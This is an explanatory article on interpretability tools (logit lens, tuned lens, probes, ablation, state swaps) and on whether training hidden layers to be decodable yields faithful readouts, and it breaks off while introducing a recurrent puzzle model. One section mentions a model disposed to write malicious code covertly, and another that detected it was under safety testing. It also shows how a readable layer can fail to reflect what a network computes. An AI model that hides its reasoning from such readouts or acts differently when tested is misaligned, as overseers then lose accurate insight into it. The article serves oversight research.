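# Training hidden layers to be decodable, and whether the result is faithful

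## Hidden layers and the tools that read them

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer combines a list of numbers using its own stored numbers, called weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and the list of numbers that one of them produces for a given input is a hidden state. In a large network, a hidden state can contain thousands of unlabeled numbers. Printing them out is easy, but working out what they stand for is much harder, and a research field called interpretability studies this problem.

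Researchers can build a tool that reads the hidden states of a finished network, or they can change the training so that the hidden states become readable. The tools and most of the vocabulary for the second approach come from the first. Training for readability also raises its own question of whether the content it makes readable is what the network uses to compute its output.

### Loss and gradient

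Training sets a network's weights. It starts from random weights and a loss, a formula that scores how wrong the output is as a single number. For a network that chooses among possible answers, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct answer. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is 1 bit if that probability was 1/2 and about 6.6 bits if it was 1/100.

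The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, measuring how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with another batch of examples.

Ordinary training applies the loss only to the output. The gradient reaches a hidden layer by passing backwards through every later layer, so the hidden layer's weights change only to the extent that they affect the output. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) concluded that the loss in image classifiers strongly pushes the last hidden layer to arrange its inputs so that a very simple classifier can read them. Any such order in the middle layers arises "only as a by-product".

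### The residual stream and the unembedding

Most of these networks are transformers, the type behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) counts four tokens for "Colosseum" in one version of Meta's Llama model. The model turns each token into a vector (an ordered list of numbers), then keeps one vector per token position and revises it layer by layer. The largest version of GPT-2, the OpenAI model on which much of this work began, has vectors of 1,600 numbers, 48 layers, and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

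A transformer layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at a single position. Both add their result to the vector they received:

h′ = h + attention(h)

next h = h′ + MLP(h′)

The state after layer 12 is the token's starting vector plus everything that the attention and MLP parts of layers 1 to 12 have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. They think of it as a channel that does no processing itself but through which all the layers communicate. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

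At the end comes the unembedding, a large matrix (written U here) that turns the last hidden state into one score for each token in the vocabulary. A normalisation step, norm, first rescales the state to a standard size. A function named softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

prediction = softmax(U · norm(last h))

The model makes such a prediction at every position in the text. To write a reply, it takes a token from the prediction at the last position, appends it, and runs again.

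### The logit lens

The vectors in the middle of a transformer have the same length as the last one, so nothing prevents a researcher from applying the unembedding to them too. The pseudonymous nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, did so with GPT-2 and found that the results often made sense. The method has the name logit lens, after "logits", the technical word for the scores. Its formula is the one above with the hidden state of any layer put in place of the last:

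logit lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(h))

Northeastern's *Week 1*, a set of university course notes, gives the example of the text "Miles Davis plays the", for which the top word at successive depths is "thing", then "jazz", then "horn" twice, and finally "trumpet". GPT-2 produced similar sequences. After the token "aut" in "autoregressive", the lens showed "oreceptor" in earlier layers and the correct "oregressive" in later ones. Wrong early guesses often had the right part of speech or register.

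The logit lens relies on the layers sharing a format, which isn't guaranteed. nostalgebraist points to two things that tend to keep the format shared. Each layer adds to the vector, which makes it easy to leave the vector mostly as it was, and weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over one big one. But a network could perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2 while rotating its vectors at each layer, and the logit lens would then return nonsense even though no information was missing. Elhage and colleagues make a related point about the residual stream as a whole. If it is rotated, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it is rotated to match, the model behaves as before, so the individual numbers in a hidden state have no fixed meaning of their own.

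Even on GPT-2, the lens gives only a partial view. One test text contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and then began to repeat it. The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the lens's top prediction only in the very last layers. Some representation of the word must have existed earlier, in a form that the unembedding does not pick up. The residual stream has plenty of room for such content, since Elhage and colleagues found that unembeddings interact mostly with a small fraction of its dimensions.

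### Where the logit lens fails

Other model families proved harder to read than GPT-2. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) report poor results on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT 125M, all openly released language models. In their example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, no interpretable prediction appeared before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction was often the input token, which is rarely a plausible next word.

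To measure how far a readout lies from the model's real prediction, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It compares two probability distributions, P and Q, over the same set of outcomes:

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over all x of P(x) · log₂( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence is the average extra surprise, in bits, for someone who relies on Q when P is correct. It is zero when the two agree exactly. Suppose the final layer (P) gives "trumpet" 90% and "horn" 10%, while the readout at a middle layer (Q) gives them 50% each. The divergence is about 0.53 bits. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.74 bits, so the order matters and the KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

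Belrose and colleagues showed that the logit lens is biased. Over a large body of text, an unbiased readout of a middle layer should give each word about the same average probability as the final layer does. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of a small and a very large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

This kind of bias can mislead. In 2024, Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to multilingual models and found that the middle layers often decoded to English, even when the models were translating from French to Chinese. The models may pass through English, but researchers at Northeastern suggest that the unembedding may simply turn any vector into English words more readily because it was trained mostly on English text.

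The poor readings come from a drift in format across layers. Belrose and colleagues compared how the numbers in the hidden state vary together at each layer of Pythia 12B, and found that the patterns were less alike the farther apart the layers were. The pattern often changed sharply at the final layer. A few dimensions with extreme values, present at some layers and absent at others, made the problem worse. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how language models choose between writing systems, notes that training never fits the intermediate states to the final unembedding, and it limits its logit lens readings to the last ten layers.

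### The tuned lens

If the middle layers use a different format, one remedy is to learn a translation. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues gives every layer its own matrix A and its own constant vector b, and applies them before the usual steps:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(A h + b))

A map of the form A h + b is affine, which means it can rotate, stretch and shift the vector but do nothing more elaborate. The model stays frozen while A and b are trained to minimize KL(final prediction ‖ tuned lens prediction), averaged over many texts. The target is the model's own final prediction, whether or not it is correct, because a map trained to predict the true next word could learn things that the model has not. Fitting all the layers takes less than an hour on one machine with eight graphics processors.

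The tuned lens is less biased than the logit lens and predicts text better at every depth. It can also show when an answer settles early. For example, when Pythia 12B processes the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, the tuned lens gives confident predictions at early layers after "It was the best of times", probably because the model has partly memorised the passage. A map fitted to one layer usually works on neighbouring layers with a modest loss of accuracy, which is consistent with a gradual drift across layers.

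Its A and b are trained to match the final prediction, so the readout may show the model's eventual prediction and miss the intermediate steps, a criticism made in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A newer alternative, the Jacobian lens, uses the same formula but replaces A with a different matrix and drops b. To get this matrix, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change to the hidden state at one layer shifts the final state at the same and later positions, and average the result over a thousand prompts. The Jacobian lens recovers meaningful words from some layers where the logit lens gives none, though readouts from roughly the first third of the model are still mostly noise.

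### Probes

The lenses can only answer in words from the model's vocabulary. A probe can look for any property for which someone has labelled examples. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the case of a network that judges whether a text is positive or negative, in which a researcher wants to know whether a certain layer also registers parts of speech. The researcher runs sentences through the network, saves the hidden states at that layer, pairs them with labels such as "noun" and "verb", and fits a small classifier to the pairs. In its simplest form the classifier is

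probe(h) = softmax(W h + b)

where W and b are new weights, fitted to the labels. The score that counts is the probe's accuracy on examples held back from the fitting.

Alain and Bengio, who introduced the name, compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. They fitted probes to ResNet-50, an image classifier with many layers, using the classifier's own categories as labels. The probes' error rate fell almost continuously through the network, from 99% on the raw input to 94% after the first block of layers, 77% around the middle and 31% after the last block. They also stopped the gradient from passing out of the probe into the network, so that the probe would measure the layers without changing them. If the gradient is allowed through, the probe's loss starts to reshape the layer it reads, which is the simplest way of training a layer to be readable.

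A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. On a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that probes on layers with random, untrained weights cut the error from 8% to 2%. A flexible probe may also memorise its examples. Belinkov describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who fit the same kind of probe to random labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. The difference tends to stay large for probes of the simple form above but is often small for more complex ones.

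### Why train for readability

One reason to train layers to be readable is to save compute. On easy inputs, the model's prediction settles well before the last layer. If the answer can be decoded at that point, the model can output it and skip the remaining layers, which is called early exit.

The other reason is human oversight. Developers mostly judge a model by its behaviour, but Barez and colleagues warn that behavioural safety measures are not robust against a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. Hidden states offer a second source of evidence. When Gurnee and colleagues examined a model with a disposition to write malicious code, the Jacobian lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick". During some safety tests of another model, it showed "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had detected the test. Nobody had trained either model to be legible, and the hope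 is that suitable training would make such readings clearer and more dependable.

### Decodable, used and faithful

A man in a supermarket is holding a shopping list. If someone looking over his shoulder can read the word "eggs", the list is legible. If she secretly changes "eggs" to "butter" and he comes home with butter, he was shopping from the list. If the items she reads are the ones that determine what he buys, her reading is a faithful account of how he shops.

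Information in a hidden state is *decodable* if a readout can recover it. It is *used* if changing it there changes the network's output in the way expected from its meaning. A readout is *faithful* if the information it reports is what the network uses to produce its output.

Whether a layer is decodable depends on the tool used to read it as well as on the layer itself. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion, printed once as a picture and once as pages of computer code. The code holds at least as much information, but a person would recognize the danger in time only from the picture. Similarly, a later layer of a network cannot contain more information about the input than the layers before it, but probes do better on later layers because the network has put the information into a form that a simple classifier can use.

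To show that a model uses the information in a hidden state, researchers have to intervene, for example by copying the state from one run of the model into another. Lincroft and colleagues take the layer-20 state at "Tower" from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, which decodes to "France" first and "Paris" third. When they copy that state into a question about which city the Colosseum is in, the model's answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

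The two reasons for training hidden layers to be decodable require different properties. With early exit, the readout becomes the output, so a good answer only has to be decodable at the layer where the model stops. An overseer needs a faithful readout, because she wants to learn from the middle layers what is shaping the final output.

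## Why a readable layer need not be the one that computes

If a probe's loss can change the layer it reads as well as the probe, training minimises a sum:

total loss = output loss + λ · readout loss

Researchers call an added term like this an auxiliary loss, and λ is its weight. Training on it makes the layer more decodable, since the readout loss measures decodability. Because of where the gradient goes, this training does not guarantee that later layers use the decodable content.

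Suppose a linear readout is r = W h + k, where h is the hidden state, W is a matrix and k is a constant. Along any direction v for which W v = 0, the readout doesn't change, because W(h + v) = W h. The gradient of the readout loss with respect to h is Wᵀg, where g is the gradient with respect to r and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. The slope of the loss along v is therefore g · (W v) = 0, so the readout loss doesn't constrain what the network stores along v.

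A layer usually has plenty of room for information that its decoder doesn't read. A yes-or-no probe that computes a single score from the 1,600 numbers in a hidden state of the largest GPT-2 depends on one direction and leaves 1,599 free. The unembedding has far more rows than the probe and may leave no direction completely free, but Elhage and colleagues found that it interacts mostly with a small fraction of the dimensions.

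The readout loss also does not control how later layers use the hidden state. Its gradient passes backwards, so it trains the weights that produce the hidden state but not the later weights, except any that the readout shares, such as the unembedding in the logit lens. Only the output loss trains the other later weights, and its value does not depend on which part of the hidden state the right answer comes from.

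### Three networks with the same readout

A network with two hidden numbers is enough to show the problem. Each input has a label y, either +1 or −1, which the network should output.

h1 = a·y

h2 = b·y

output = c1·h1 + c2·h2

The readout reads only h1. With a = 1, it always gives the right label. For an input with y = +1, the output is c1 + c2·b, so every network in which these two terms add up to 1 is correct. Here are three of them:

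| Network | c1 | c2·b | Readout | Output | Output with h1 set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Parallel copy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cancellation | −9 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The reuse network computes its output from the readable number. In the parallel-copy network, h1 is readable, but the network computes its output from h2. In the cancellation network, h2 overshoots and h1 offsets the excess, so the readable number has a large effect in the direction opposite to its meaning. Researchers have measured cancellation in a trained network, although this example looks contrived.

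For y = −1, every sign flips and the networks still agree. The networks have the same readout loss and the same output loss on every possible input, so more data from the same task would not distinguish them.

### What weight decay adds

Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, can break the tie. In this example it penalises a² + b² + c1² + c2². The reuse network's penalty is smallest, at 2, when a = c1 = 1 and the other weights are zero. The parallel-copy network needs a = 1 for the readout and b·c2 = 1, so its smallest penalty is 3, at b = c2 = 1. The cancellation network's penalty is at least 102.

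Without the readout loss, the network could drop h1 and work through h2 for a total of 2, the same total as the route through h1. With the readout loss, the network has to build h1 either way, so reusing it adds only 1, while a second route adds 2.

The advantage depends on the strength of the readable signal. If the readout multiplies h1 by ten, then a needs to be only 0.1, and a network that used h1 alone would need c1 = 10, whose square is 100. With a fixed at 0.1, the correct network with the smallest sum of squared weights sends 1% of its output through h1 and 99% through h2.

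Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the general case for linear networks with two layers of weights, W1 and W2. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W1 with Q W1 and W2 with W2 Q⁻¹ changes the hidden states but not the output. The hidden layer can also carry content that is irrelevant to the task, as long as W2 cancels it. They could therefore choose a solution whose hidden states form an elephant when plotted. They also reshaped the activations of a nonlinear handwritten-digit classifier into a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted class for any training image.

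The solutions with the smallest sum of squared weights are far more constrained. The training data determine their hidden states up to a rotation or reflection, and those states contain nothing irrelevant to the task. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights also constrains the solutions this way, but requiring good performance on new data or robustness to noisy inputs does not. This supports the view that weight decay is a pressure towards reuse, but only a modest one, because the proof concerns exact minima in linear networks, whereas training a large model balances a small weight penalty against the rest of the loss.

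### Vision transformers that decode backwards

The same freedom exists in trained models. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and keeps a vector for each. It also keeps a vector for a class token, an extra position that collects information from the patches through attention. In most classifiers, the classification head computes the final scores from the class token alone. Researchers often apply the head to the patch vectors too, as an image version of the logit lens, and expect patches that show an elephant to score high for "elephant".

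Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested this expectation on 25 classifiers and 41 CLIP-type models, which learn to match images with captions. For each image, they averaged the score for the correct class separately over the object patches and the background patches. In the CLIP-type models, this score is the patch's similarity to a caption such as "a photo of a cat". Their measure, A, is the share of images in which the object patches have the higher average. They call a model aligned if A is at least two thirds and inverted if it is below one third.

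Nineteen of the classifiers were aligned, and 17 of those had an A above 90%. All 41 CLIP-type models were inverted, with A between 1.5% and 22.5%, so in these models the background nearly always looks more like the object than the object itself does.

Inverted models can still classify accurately. ViT-B/16, a standard classifier, had an A of 98.4% and an accuracy of 91.2%. The same architecture trained with a different optimisation method had an A of 6.4% and an accuracy of 92.4%. In one setting with synthetic images, Schaffer and colleagues found that three training runs differing only in their random seed produced an aligned model, an inverted model and one in between.

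They also proved that the output loss cannot favour one pattern over the other. Their toy transformer has a single attention layer and classifies a one-dimensional image in which one position holds an object. Let eₙ be the evidence for a class at patch n, and s the sum of this evidence over all patches. The attention layer adds α·s to every token, where α is a constant, and the head divides by α and takes the logarithm. Apart from a constant for each class, the scores are

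class token: log(α·s / α) = log s

patch n: log((eₙ + α·s) / α) = log(s + eₙ/α)

The class token's score is optimal and does not depend on α, but the patch scores do. In an example with two patches, the evidence is 3 on the object and 1 on the background, so s = 4. The class token scores log 4 for any α. With α = 1, the object patch scores log 7 and the background patch log 5. With α = −1, the object patch scores log 1 and the background patch log 3. According to the theorem, every positive α gives an aligned pattern when averaged over images, and every α of −1 or below gives an inverted one. As α grows large in either direction, all patches approach the same score.

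The toy model's head reads only the class token, so the final patch vectors have no effect on the output, even when their pattern is aligned. Most of the measurements on real models come from one layer earlier, where the patches still feed the class token, so the theorem doesn't explain why any particular model is aligned or inverted. Nobody had trained these models on a patch readout either. The results do show that a good output doesn't imply a meaningful readout.

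### Presence and use

Probes can detect information that a model doesn't use, as language researchers found some years earlier, when probing was a popular way to find out what a model relies on. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the models only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so knowing the tense could not help. In one type of model, a probe for tense was still right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% after training on the same number of ordinary pairs and 50% by chance.

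Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors the models started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to about 63% in both cases, which is still above chance. In another experiment, on artificial strings of letters, Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random, though it had no bearing on the task. A probe could still detect the letter with accuracy well above chance. Models with smaller hidden states retained less of this useless information and did the task just as well, so spare capacity seems to be part of the reason it survives.

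A probe's success therefore leaves the question of use open. Several tests can help to answer it, and each has its own blind spots.

### Ablation

Ablation means removing the information and seeing what happens to the output. In the example above, setting h1 to zero gives 0 for reuse, 1 for the parallel copy and 10 for cancellation, so the three results differ.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical properties from the hidden states of BERT, a Google model that predicts missing words. Because a property may occupy many directions in a real hidden state, they fitted a linear probe to the last hidden layer, deleted the directions it used, fitted a new probe to what remained, and repeated this until no probe did better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted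 the missing word correctly about 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word prediction afterwards | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine categories | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse categories | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
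| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe identified the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the same answer, yet deleting this information did not hurt the model's performance. Deleting information about coarse parts of speech lowered performance by 32 points. Across the properties, a probe's accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much deletion hurt performance.

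The first row shows why the control is necessary. Word prediction falls from 94% to 7%, but deleting 738 random directions does nearly as much damage, because BERT's hidden state has only 768 numbers. Deleting a property can also remove information correlated with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the true labels of the deleted property and retrained the output step. Word prediction recovered to at least 92% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached 74%.

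A probe can rely partly on features that the model uses and partly on others. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a test of this on a true/false probe in Google's Gemma-2-9B, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Deleting the same number of features flipped 6% when they mattered only to the probe and 1% when they were chosen at random.

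Ablation can fail to detect that a model uses some information, as well as exaggerate that use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point to backup components, which are normally inactive and take over when another component fails. The output then barely changes, even though the model was using the deleted information. An intervention may also be too narrow. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) studies two models in which probes can decode spatial content. Intervening on a single direction worked in Chameleon-7B but failed in BAGEL. Widening the intervention in BAGEL to 16 directions still had no effect specific to spatial content, apparently because the information is entangled with the model's general abilities.

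### Swapping states between inputs

Setting a number to zero can create a value that the network never produces. In the example, h1 is always +1 or −1. A swap avoids this by taking the value from a run on another input. If h1 comes from a run with y = −1 and everything else from a run with y = +1, the reuse network outputs −1, the parallel-copy network 1 and the cancellation network 19. The swap is also a stricter test than ablation, because the readout's meaning implies a specific output, −1.

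The same can be done along any direction v of length 1 in a large hidden state:

new h = h + (v · h_source − v · h) v

This replaces the state's component along v with the component from the source input and leaves the rest alone.

The swap covers only what the readout reads because copying the whole hidden state would copy everything that determines the output, giving −1 in all three networks. The Eiffel Tower swap described earlier has this limit. If copying a whole state changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", the state carried the location and the model used it, but the part that decodes to "Paris" need not be the part that changed the answer.

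### Refitting the probe

After removing the part of a layer that the readout uses, a researcher can fit a new probe to the rest. In the parallel-copy and cancellation networks, the new probe decodes y from h2. Refitting reveals spare copies that ablation alone may miss, but it cannot show that the network uses them. If the reuse network had b = 1 and c2 = 0, for example, h2 would hold a perfect copy of y that had no effect on the output.

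The new probe may also settle on a useless direction. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) probed Meta's Llama-2-7B for the birth years of people in 8,000 prompts, using the hidden state at the last token of each name. They compared a least-squares probe, which only minimises error, with a ridge probe, which also penalises large weights. The least-squares probe fitted the data better, with a squared error of 0.07 against 0.25. They then swapped the values along each probe's direction between people and compared the model's predicted decade of birth with that of the person who supplied the value. The squared error was 13.7 with the least-squares direction, the same as with no swap. It fell to 7.1 with the ridge direction and 6.4 with a direction trained on the swaps themselves.

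The cause is a known weakness of least squares. If the directions in the hidden state are chosen so that they vary independently of one another, the probe gives each direction the weight

weight = covariance with the target / (variance along the direction + penalty)

Without the ridge penalty, the probe can give an enormous weight to a direction along which the states hardly vary, because it divides a tiny covariance by a variance close to zero. That covariance may be due to chance. Many such directions together help the probe decode, but the model's output doesn't depend on them. The penalty adds to the variance, which keeps the divisor from getting close to zero.

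Testing on new data exposed the problem in Llama, where the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, but not in a small transformer that Emneby and colleagues also examined. In that transformer, the least-squares probe was still about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe on new data, yet steering along the least-squares probe's direction had almost no effect. A failed intervention may therefore result from a badly chosen direction and provide no evidence about the layer. Earlier work had shown that Llama-2-7B has a usable direction for birth years. The ridge result also depends on interventions, because Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty size by how well the swaps worked.

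### Nonlinear probes

A linear probe can miss a copy altogether. Suppose a layer holds h2 = s·y and h3 = s, where s is +1 or −1 at random. No weighted sum of the two is correlated with y, so a least-squares probe cannot detect y. But their product is y, because s² = 1, and a later layer or a nonlinear probe can compute it. The deletion procedure of Elazar and colleagues stops when linear probes fail, so information stored in this form would survive it.

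When a powerful probe succeeds, it is hard to know whether the layer contains the property or the probe is responsible for the result. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that an overly complex probe may largely have learned the task itself. Barez and colleagues note that such a probe may even exploit noise and score well when the hidden state does not contain the property. Larger probes are not reliably better at finding a property either. Ravichander and colleagues tried probes with one or two layers and between 10 and 1,000 units, and the larger ones were not consistently more accurate. Success with a nonlinear probe is therefore a reason to look for a hidden copy of the property, while failure is only weak evidence that there is none.

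### States that never occur

Even when every number in a swap comes from a real input, the combination may be new. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with natural states that fill a disc. Suppose the disc has radius 1 and is centred at the origin. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They prove that exhaustively swapping coordinates must eventually produce a state outside the natural region unless that region is a box lined up with the axes. They also found such states in practice with three common intervention methods. Some are harmless because the later layers do not respond to the difference, while others switch on a pathway that natural inputs never activate.

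Makelov and colleagues show how a swap can then succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is +1 or −1 depending on the input, but no later layer uses it. The second would change the output if it were nonzero, but it is 0 on every input. Neither number therefore carries information that the network uses. Suppose we then swap along the diagonal between them, from an input with state (1, 0) into one with state (−1, 0). The formula above gives (0, 1). The second number is now nonzero, so the output changes as if the diagonal did carry such information. Makelov and colleagues found cases of this in real language models, mostly inside MLP layers, and argue that swaps in the residual stream are less prone to it.

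To find out how often this happens, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways are inactive on all the test prompts, so switching them off reveals which successful interventions depended on them. Measuring how far the altered state lies from the nearest natural one was useless as a safeguard. On a task in which the model chooses "he" or "she", this measure ranked a false success as more suspicious than a genuine one only 21% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

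A check on the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen forced each neuron after the intervention back into its range in natural runs with the same output, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. This identified most false successes when individual neurons had left their range, but it was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual.

False successes seem to be rare in ordinary use. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range, although the check would miss unusual combinations of in-range values. The risk is higher when an algorithm searches for a direction that makes the swap succeed, which is a concern for methods that train on state swaps. In tests on the "he" or "she" task with planted pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range, 81% to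 100% of the successes found by such a search depended mostly on those pathways. Liu and Chen also ran a search on an unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B, and barred it from the direction that the model appeared to use for singular and plural. The search still found directions that worked, and about 30% of the resulting successes depended on out-of-range activity.

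## Deep supervision of intermediate layers

Deep supervision applies an auxiliary loss to many layers at once. Each hidden layer gets its own classifier, which learns together with the network to predict the answer. Write L_final for the loss at the output, L₁, L₂ and so on for the losses of the attached classifiers, and λ₁, λ₂ and so on for their weights. The objective is

total loss = L_final + λ₁·L₁ + λ₂·L₂ + ...

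The gradient at a hidden state hₖ then combines the loss attached at that layer with every loss further up:

gradient at hₖ = λₖ·gₖ + sum over later layers l of λₗ·J(k→l)ᵀ·gₗ

Here gₗ is the gradient of layer l's loss with respect to its own hidden state, and the matrix J(k→l) describes how a small change in hₖ shifts hₗ. The output loss counts as the last term of the sum, with weight 1. J(k→l) is a product with one factor for each layer in between. If every factor halves the gradient, the gradient from a loss twenty layers up shrinks to about a millionth of its original size by the time it reaches hₖ. The term λₖ·gₖ has no such factors, so layer k gets a direct signal however deep the network is.

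### Origin in image classifiers

Weak gradients in early layers were a problem in 2014, when Lee and colleagues proposed Deeply-Supervised Nets. According to *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision* (2015), they put a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, on every hidden layer and minimised the sum of the final loss and these "companion losses". GoogLeNet, an image classifier from the same year, had two extra classifiers, each with its loss weighted by 0.3. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) says they were meant to strengthen the gradient, help the lower layers tell classes apart and reduce overfitting. GoogLeNet's developers discarded both classifiers after training, so they were not using them to make the layers decodable.

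Easier optimisation may not have been the main benefit either. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), a follow-up on the same family of networks, found that networks with and without the extra classifiers progressed virtually identically until late in training, when the one with them reached slightly higher accuracy. Removing the lower classifier did no harm. The paper concludes that the classifiers act as a regulariser, which limits overfitting. *Dynamic Hierarchical Mimicking Towards Consistent Optimization Objectives* (2020) warns that carelessly attaching simple classifiers to very deep networks can even lower accuracy.

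### Why an early loss can hurt later layers

Suppose each image has three features, a, s and t, each equal to +1 or −1. The label is always the product s·t, and a matches the label on 80% of images. A hidden layer has room for only two of the three. A linear classifier on that layer scores 80% if the layer keeps a, but only 50% if it keeps s and t, because neither is correlated with the label on its own. The early loss therefore favours keeping a. Later layers could have multiplied s by t to get every label right, but with one of the two missing they can't do better than 80%. If the layer had room for all three features, the early loss wouldn't lower the later layers' accuracy.

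Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017) measured this kind of interference in *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, while building a network that could stop early on easy images. They attached one extra classifier to a ResNet, at one of six depths, and gave its loss the same weight as the final classifier's. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, this cut the final classifier's accuracy by up to 7%, with larger drops when the extra classifier was attached earlier. They suspect that the early layers became tuned to the nearby classifier and lost information that the later layers needed.

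They addressed this with dense connections, which pass each layer's output directly to all later layers. DenseNet, a network of this type, suffered much less from an early classifier. A separate problem is that early layers usually hold fine detail but lack the overview needed to classify a whole image. The Multi-Scale Dense Network addresses this as well by computing both coarse and fine features at every depth. The classifiers read only the coarse features, while the fine ones remain available to later layers.

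This works well for early exit, but an overseer has reason to be wary of it. Dense connections protect accuracy by letting later layers bypass the features that the early loss has shaped. A parallel copy would use the same bypass, and the final accuracy doesn't show how much of the answer comes through it.

### Information lost in exchange for separability

In *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021) trained the early layers of a network without any influence from the final loss. To save memory, they divided a 32-layer ResNet into modules and blocked the gradient between them, so that each module learned only from its own classifier. On the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset, test error rose from 7.37% with ordinary training to 24.59% with 16 modules.

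Wang and colleagues then froze the networks and fitted a linear classifier to every layer. In the first one or few modules, the locally trained features separated the classes far better than the ordinary network's features did. In later modules, the locally trained features barely improved, while the ordinary network's kept improving and eventually overtook them.

They also estimated how much information each layer held about the image and about the label. They trained a decoder to reconstruct the image from the hidden state, and they measured how well a convolutional network trained on the hidden state could predict the label. In the ordinary network, label information stayed constant through the layers while image information declined gradually. With local training, both dropped sharply within the first few modules. Local training made the early layers easier to decode with a linear probe,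 but those layers held less information about the label.

The repair was to make each module preserve its input as well as classify it:

module loss = λ₁·reconstruction error + λ₂·classification loss

Wang and colleagues also replaced the linear classifiers with small networks, and in one version the classification loss was contrastive, meaning that it pulls together the states of images from the same class. The test errors separate these changes:

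| Training of each module | 2 modules | 4 modules | 8 modules | 16 modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 10.30% | 16.07% | 21.19% | 24.59% |
| Small network as classifier | 8.69% | 11.48% | 14.17% | 16.21% |
| Small network and reconstruction | 8.13% | 8.64% | 11.40% | 14.23% |
| Contrastive loss and reconstruction | 7.76% | 8.58% | 11.13% | 12.75% |

With 16 modules, the more flexible classifier recovered most of the lost accuracy, before the reconstruction term was added. A linear readout is the easiest kind to interpret, but requiring one reduced accuracy the most here. The drop in accuracy can also disappear when there are few early losses. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, a 101-layer ResNet trained in two modules with the reconstruction term had an error of 21.85%, against 22.03% for ordinary training.

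### Supervising repeated passes

A network can also run the same layers many times and apply the loss after each pass. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced a small network of this kind, known as HRM, for puzzles such as Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI, a benchmark in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The Sudoku training set had only 1,000 puzzles. HRM keeps two hidden states, a low-level one (zL) and a high-level one (zH), and updates them with two small transformers:

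zL ← fL(zL + zH + x), twice

zH ← fH(zL + zH), once

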